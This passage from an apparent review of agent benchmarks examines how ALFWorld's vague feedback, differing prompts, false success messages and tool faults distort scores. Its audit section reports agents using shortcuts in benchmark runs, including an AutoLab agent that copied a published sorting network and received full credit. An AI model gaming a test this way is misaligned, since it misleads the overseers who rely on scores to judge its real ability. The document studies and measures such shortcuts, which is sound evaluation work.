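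The benchmark has no condition in which players receive the rules, so its scores cannot be used to tell a failure to learn the rules from a failure to plan. Records of individual runs show both kinds of failure. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which guests could not stay next to each other but planned badly, giving away the safe rooms too early and leaving nowhere to put the last guest. In a game about combining gems, the same model misjudged the rules, concluding from one failed combination that no gems of that level could be combined. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible score was 791.

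Li and colleagues also tested whether agents had learned a rule or just a successful action. They compared games that stayed the same on every attempt with versions that changed the characters or menus but kept the rules. Opus 5 improved by an average of 4.1 points per attempt when nothing changed and by 3.5 points when the details changed. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell from 4.9 points to 2.2. In one game, GPT-5 Mini had to choose dishes for a king with hidden tastes. In three of its five attempts, it served the first item on the menu at every banquet, even though the menu changed and the king had rejected some of those dishes.

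Researchers can add the missing condition to many existing environments without rewriting them. *Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides 179 image-based tasks with software layers that change the stated rules, the image captions, or how much history the agent can read, without changing how the task itself works. In the paper's training experiments, removing the stated rules of a game could prevent a model from learning to play it at all.

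How much of its history an agent can see affects any diagnosis of rule learning. When Meng and colleagues tested untrained models on multi-step tasks, the models saw only the current image and none of their earlier actions. Without that history, an agent cannot connect a failure with the action that caused it, so it cannot learn a hidden rule from experience, however capable it is.

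## Whether scores from ambiguous interfaces are fair and comparable

Published success rates for the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld's 134 unseen games include 13.4%, 18.7% and 68.7%. The games and the failure message were the same in all three cases, but the prompts differed. Readers need to know how researchers obtained such scores to compare them. Whether a score is fair depends on what it is supposed to measure.

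### One model in three studies

The 13.4% comes from the ALIGN study and the 18.7% from LOOKOUT. The 68.7% comes from the study that added a helper to infer hidden rules, and is the score without that helper.

| | Liu and colleagues | Chen and Chen | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 18 (13.4%) | 25 (18.7%) | 92 (68.7%) |
| Help in the prompt | Types of command | Every admissible action, at each step | Types of command and worked examples |
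| Reasoning written before acting | None | Yes | A short thought |
| History the agent can read | Whole game | Last two steps | Whole game |
| Step limit | Not stated | 50 | 50 |

The 5-point gap between the two lower scores may be due to chance. If we treat them as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gap is about −4 to 14 points.

The highest score, 68.7%, is far outside that range, and the worked examples probably explain much of the gap. In the ALIGN study, adding the examples from the original ReAct paper raised the same model's score from 13.4% to 44.8%, while asking for a written thought without examples raised it only to 19.4%. The score with examples is still 24 points below the highest. Chen and colleagues took their examples and command descriptions from AgentBoard, another collection of agent tests, and these may suit the model better. AgentBoard can also show the agent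 its valid actions, which would have helped if that setting was on.

With a list of valid actions at every turn, the model won 44.0% of games in Liu and colleagues' study but only 18.7% in Chen and Chen's. This difference is harder to explain, but memory is the most likely reason. An agent that sees only its last two steps cannot tell which cabinets it has already searched, so it may keep going back to them.

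Rules about response format could also affect scores. Chen and Chen used a prompt from verl-agent, a software package for training agents, and treated any response without a properly tagged action as an invalid command. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which adapts the same prompt, describes a second rule inherited from that package, which makes a response invalid if it contains Chinese characters. An invalid response still uses up a turn. If LOOKOUT also applied the rule about Chinese characters, a Qwen model that slipped into Chinese while reasoning would have lost turns for a reason unrelated to household tasks.

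In Chen and Chen's tests, the model won no games without the action list. The ALIGN prompt describes the commands in words, so the model could win some games without a list. The same model's score therefore ranges from 0% to 68.7% with no change to the "Nothing happens." message.

Differences in the prompt seem to affect scores much more than random variation between laboratories does. The developers of the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning reported a score of 90.8%. Using the prompt it was trained with, Liu and colleagues measured 89.6%, and Chen and Chen measured 91.8%. The same model scored 35.0% with the ALIGN study's own prompt.

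A table that combined scores from different papers would therefore give a misleading ranking. Qwen2.5-7B, at 68.7%, would be 40 points ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, which won 28.4% of games without worked examples in the ALIGN study. The larger GPT-4.1, at 73.9%, would be only five points ahead of the 7B model. "Score" can also refer to different measures. Chen and colleagues mainly report a process score, which gives partial credit and is 80.0 for the same 68.7% run.

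### Prompts that explain the message

Some researchers don't change the message but tell the agent what it means. The *State-OPD* prompt, for example, explains that the message indicates an invalid action or a wrong command format. This warns the agent not to read the message as a description of an empty room, but it doesn't identify which rule the agent broke.

The explanation is also sometimes false. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) includes a prompt in which an agent at shelf 1 has entered `go to desk 1` twice and received "Nothing happens." both times. The command is correctly formed and is on the agent's list of admissible actions.

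A failure of the script in LOOKOUT suggests why. In one of the two games it lost in familiar rooms, the script stood at a drawer and needed CDs that lay on a desk. The desk and the drawer share a location in the simulation, so `go to desk 1` returned "Nothing happens" and the script never looked at the desk. The agent at the shelf was probably already at the desk too. An agent that believed the *State-OPD* explanation would conclude that it had made an error, when it only needed to use or examine the desk from where it stood.

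An agent's weights can also encode an explanation that is not visible in the prompt. *Cortex* trains a model to behave as it would with helpful text in its prompt, then removes the text. Its tests include agents that learn from earlier experience in environments such as ALFWorld. It defines the *context gap* as performance with the text minus performance without it, which is the same calculation as the knowledge gap when the text states the rules. After such training, two agents could receive identical prompts and messages while only one had to discover the rules. A fair comparison therefore requires reporting what the model learned about the environment beforehand, as well as what it was told during the test.

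### What an agent should have to work out

Liu and colleagues argue that a poor interface hides an agent's true reasoning ability. They also object that researchers often adjust an interface to suit their own method, so readers cannot tell whether a higher score comes from the method or the adjustment. The results for Qwen2.5-7B support both points. But they go too far when they claim that the problem affects all agents, whatever the ability of their model, because the trained model hardly gained from ALIGN in its usual set-up.

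Cui and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in TALES. They keep each game in its original form and criticise other benchmarks for giving agents "an excessive amount of expert knowledge" about constraints they should discover. They tell the agent only that it is playing a text game, should aim for the highest score, should reply with one short phrase, and can try `help` when stuck. They count *inductive reasoning*, the ability to derive an environment's rules by exploring it, among the four skills the benchmark tests, so an agent that never works out why it cannot take a second CD has failed at something TALES is meant to measure.

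Their case is weaker for ALFWorld than for the other games, which all give informative error messages. Cui and colleagues themselves note that in the original ALFWorld framework, visual observations compensated for the limited text. A text-only agent doesn't receive those observations, so keeping the original wording does not fully preserve the original test.

Researchers also use the benchmark differently now. Shridhar and colleagues trained BUTLER on ALFWorld games before testing it, and they wanted it to learn the preconditions for actions during that training. A general-purpose model with a short prompt has to learn them within a single game, from the same "Nothing happens" message.

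The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a 2025 guide to building such tests by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, offers a way to judge between these views. It says that an agent with the ability a benchmark targets should be able to solve the task, and an agent without that ability should not. The next table applies these two requirements to ALFWorld with its original messages.

| What the score is said to measure | Can an agent with the ability still fail? | Can an agent without it still succeed? |
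|---|---|---|
| Planning household tasks | Yes, if it does not know the rules | Yes, by following a fixed routine |
| Learning hidden rules from feedback | Yes, if it plans badly or runs out of steps | Yes, if it already knows the rules |
| How well a whole system works with this software | No, because the interface is part of the system | No, for the same reason |

If the test is meant to measure planning, a message that doesn't name the broken rule is unfair to some agents. GPT-4.1 lost most of its heating games with the original messages but won most of them with ALIGN's interface, so it could evidently plan them. Naming the rule makes the test a better measure of planning, but still not a good one, since a simple script wins every unseen game.

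If the target is rule learning, "Nothing happens." is a legitimate part of the test, because a more specific message would give away some of what the agent is supposed to work out. The main problem for such a test is that ALFWorld's rules have been public since 2020, and Cui and colleagues think that many leading models have probably seen material from their games in training. When TALES was first released, the best ALFWorld score was 83.3%. Several models have since won every game, but it is unclear from these scores whether the newer models are better at inferring rules or have just seen more of them. A better test of rule learning would keep the feedback sparse but change the rules, as Liu did with the 56 invented worlds.

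The last row covers people who want to know how a complete product will perform. If the software it will run on gives vague error messages, a test with the same messages is fair, and a test with clearer ones would overstate the product's performance. The resulting score is weak evidence of how the model would do with other software.

Most papers that report ALFWorld scores use them as evidence that a model or training method makes agents better at reasoning and planning. But a low score with the original feedback messages is weak evidence that an agent reasons or plans poorly, unless the agent was given the environment's rules. Defenders of the original messages have a good argument only when they present the score as a test of whether agents can discover those rules.

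### Messages that report success when nothing happened

The message "Nothing happens." is vague but usually true, whereas some benchmarks give agents false feedback. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares the information that simulated tools give agents with what the tools' code does. Its clearest case is MedAgentBench, in which agents look up and update patient records in a simulated hospital system.

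The software passes an agent's read requests to the simulated system, but not its write requests. It checks only that a write request is valid JSON, then replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully" without changing any record. The benchmark's developers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but the agent's prompt and tool descriptions don't mention it.

The grader relies on the same success message. In the 150 of the benchmark's 300 cases that require an action, it looks for this message in the transcript and examines the contents of the request, but it never checks the stored record for the change. The published success rates for actions, which range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure how often an agent wrote the expected request, not whether it updated a record.

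The false message probably affects different agents differently. An agent that trusts it loses nothing, but one that reads the record back will find no change and may waste steps or send the request again. A real system would also reject some well-formed requests, such as one with a missing medical code. The agent could then correct its mistake, but it gets no such chance in MedAgentBench. The false message could therefore lower a score as well as raise it. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that it changed any published result.

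They found a different fault in τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Agents in ALFWorld have to discover unstated rules, but here the agent is given a rule that the software does not enforce. According to its description, a tool for adding mobile data requires an active phone line, but a programmer had disabled the check. In their test, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

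The fault can change a grade from full marks to a fail. The researchers built 1,120 sequences in which an agent adds data to a suspended line and then reactivates it. The benchmark's grader gave every sequence full marks, but failed every one after they repaired the tool so that it refused the request. They designed these sequences to trigger the fault, though. When they replayed ten reference solutions to check for this fault and one other, none encountered either. The faults are real, but there is no evidence yet that they have distorted many scores.

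Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that a simplification is harmless exactly when the interface discloses it to the agent. By this rule, the misleading line about walking in the ALIGN study's basic prompt is a defect, but ALFWorld's reply is not, because it contains no false promise.

### What audits have found

Protocol validity is the name that Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, give to one of the checklist's two requirements. A score supports a claim about an ability only if the test keeps that ability necessary for success. Their audit method, HackDetect, looks for three things in the record of a run: the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. Where they have a comparison score, they calculate the *Mislead gap*,

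G = S_exploit − S_intended,

which is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

Auditors examined 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of shortcuts and their use in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science and 66.7% of tasks in AutoLab. In one AutoLab task, an agent asked to design an efficient sorting network wrote out a published optimal design, with no sign of searching for one, and received full credit. Where the auditors could make a paired comparison, scores were inflated by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. This range covers only cases where they had found a shortcut and could measure its effect, so it does not estimate how inflated a typical benchmark score is.

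HackDetect would not detect the main problem with "Nothing happens.", which is that the message lowers scores. An auditor would need the opposite comparison, between the original score and the score with clearer messages or stated rules. The four-condition test described earlier includes this comparison.

Other auditors check a benchmark's files for mistakes before any agent runs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which uses language models to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading code and software environment. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions named a data file recorded at 1000 Hz, but the reference solution used a different one recorded at 100 Hz. In another, the instructions required chemical structures,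 but the grading code checked for drug names. Several rounds of human review had missed both defects.

On 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, BenchGuard found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified independently (83.3%), with the findings of five models combined. The audit cost less than $15. BenchGuard also reports problems that the experts did not list, and the study does not establish how many of those are real, so a person still has to check its findings.

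A benchmark can pass such an audit and still give poor feedback. BenchGuard's categories include unclear instructions, faulty graders and missing software, but none specifically covers an error message that leaves the agent unable to tell what went wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues similarly found that none of the 27 categories in three published audit schemes covered false reports of success. In a test with deliberately planted faults, their own automated checker raised 25 flags with no false alarms, but it missed most of the faults. For messages like ALFWorld's, reading transcripts and rerunning games with different wording remain better methods.

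### Whether one shared set-up would solve the problem

If private adjustments spoil comparisons, researchers could agree to run every model in the same software, as Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*. They point out that some frameworks record a failed action in a special format that helps the agent recover, while others don't distinguish it from the surrounding text. The service that runs the model can also affect the score. In one of their examples, a prompt works through OpenAI's service but a content filter blocks it on Microsoft's, and the benchmark would record this as the agent's failure.

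In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven benchmarks into a common set-up, kept the original rules for success, and compared the results with the published scores.

| Benchmark and model | Published score | Score in the common set-up |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench databases, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench retail, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
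| τ-bench retail, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

The gain on the database tasks seems to come mostly from the command format. The original software often could not read GPT-3.5-Turbo's output, and a structured format for calling tools reduced these errors. In the retail tasks, the change reversed the ranking of the two models.

GPT-4o is generally stronger than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so its loss suggests that the shared set-up suited it poorly. The transcripts suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the required format. A shared interface gives every model the same conditions, but one model may still handle them much better than another. *UniACE* acknowledges this and aims to make the effect of the set-up explicit, without claiming to remove it. Similarly, giving every ALFWorld agent identical messages would make their scores more comparable, but not necessarily fair.

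### The cost of changing the messages

If ALFWorld's maintainers replaced the message "Nothing happens.", new scores could not be compared directly with old ones. An improvement from 70% to 85% might come from a better agent or from better messages. This is a serious objection to replacing the message, although differences in prompts and the change from `put` to `move` already make the old scores less comparable than they seem.

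An interface also has no single correct rewrite. With its usual generating models, ALIGN produced an interface that raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 60.4%. When Liu and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini for the analysis and testing, the new interface raised it to 64.9%, or six more games. The difference could be chance, but two teams that both report a score "with ALIGN" might be using different messages.

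The same issue affects comparisons within the ALIGN study. In its main results, each agent design uses an interface generated from its own failures, and ReAct scores 63.4% to the vanilla agent's 60.4%. When ReAct uses the vanilla agent's interface, it scores 59.0%, slightly below the vanilla agent. These differences amount to only a few games, so neither ranking is reliable. Even so, a benchmark that adopted clearer messages would need to use the same ones for every agent.

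The simplest solution is to keep the original ALFWorld and release the rewritten version under a new name. OpenAI did something similar with SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that leaves out unreliable tasks. Tu and colleagues note that later reviews found faults in that subset too, so a rewritten ALFWorld would also need version numbers.

Running both versions is affordable. Liu and colleagues put the cost of testing GPT-4.1 on all 134 games at about $25 with the original messages. Testing with ALIGN costs about 58% as much, or roughly $14, because the agent wastes fewer steps. Generating the interface cost about $9.40, and other researchers can reuse it. Testing a more expensive model, or one that reasons at length, would cost more, but for most studies the expense is small compared with the cost of developing the agent.

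### What a fair report would contain

Some of the items below are recommendations from the studies. The others are not, but the evidence gives good reasons to include them.

| What to report | Where the item comes from |
|---|---|
| The score of a simple script | Chen and Chen recommend it |
| A score with altered observations or action lists | Chen and Chen recommend it |
| Evidence that success required the claimed ability | Shao and colleagues recommend it |
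| The complete set-up, including the prompt, tools and memory | *UniACE* treats it as part of the result |
| Scores with the original and the rewritten messages | Follows from ALIGN's results |
| The exact text of every message, and the software release | Follows from the differences between ALIGN interfaces and from the change to `move` |
| The step limit and the treatment of malformed responses | Follows from the cost of failed commands in steps |
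| What the model learned about the environment in training | Follows from the results for trained agents |
| The number of games and the uncertainty | Follows from the small test sets |

The script's score shows how much of the benchmark an agent could complete by following a routine. The score needs a short description so that readers don't take the ALFWorld script's 100% to mean that a newcomer should find the games easy. Testing the agent on the altered interface separately checks whether it uses what it reads. Chen and Chen ran all their tests in 15 to 40 minutes per agent on one graphics processor.

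Comparing scores from the original and rewritten messages requires everything else to stay the same. If the rewritten version also adds rules to the opening instructions, researchers should report that condition separately. They should also publish the messages, as Liu and colleagues did for their audit, so readers can judge whether any of them gives away part of a solution. A sample of full transcripts would let others look for failures the scores do not show.

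Even 134 games is a small sample. A score of 68.7% on that many games has a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. The ALFWorld part of TALES has only 12 games, so each one is worth 8.3 points.

The basic Qwen2.5-7B agent won 13.4% of the 134 unseen games with the original messages and 51.5% with only the messages rewritten. It had no worked examples or action list in either case. A script that knows the rules wins all 134. Reporting these results together would show that the low first score was not a good measure of the model's planning, and that the agent still lost nearly half the games when the messages were clearer.

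The step limit would still be unknown, because Liu and colleagues do not state one. The agent was slow even in games it won, so a 20-step limit like the one in the *LifeMem* prompt would probably have lowered its score of 13.4% further.
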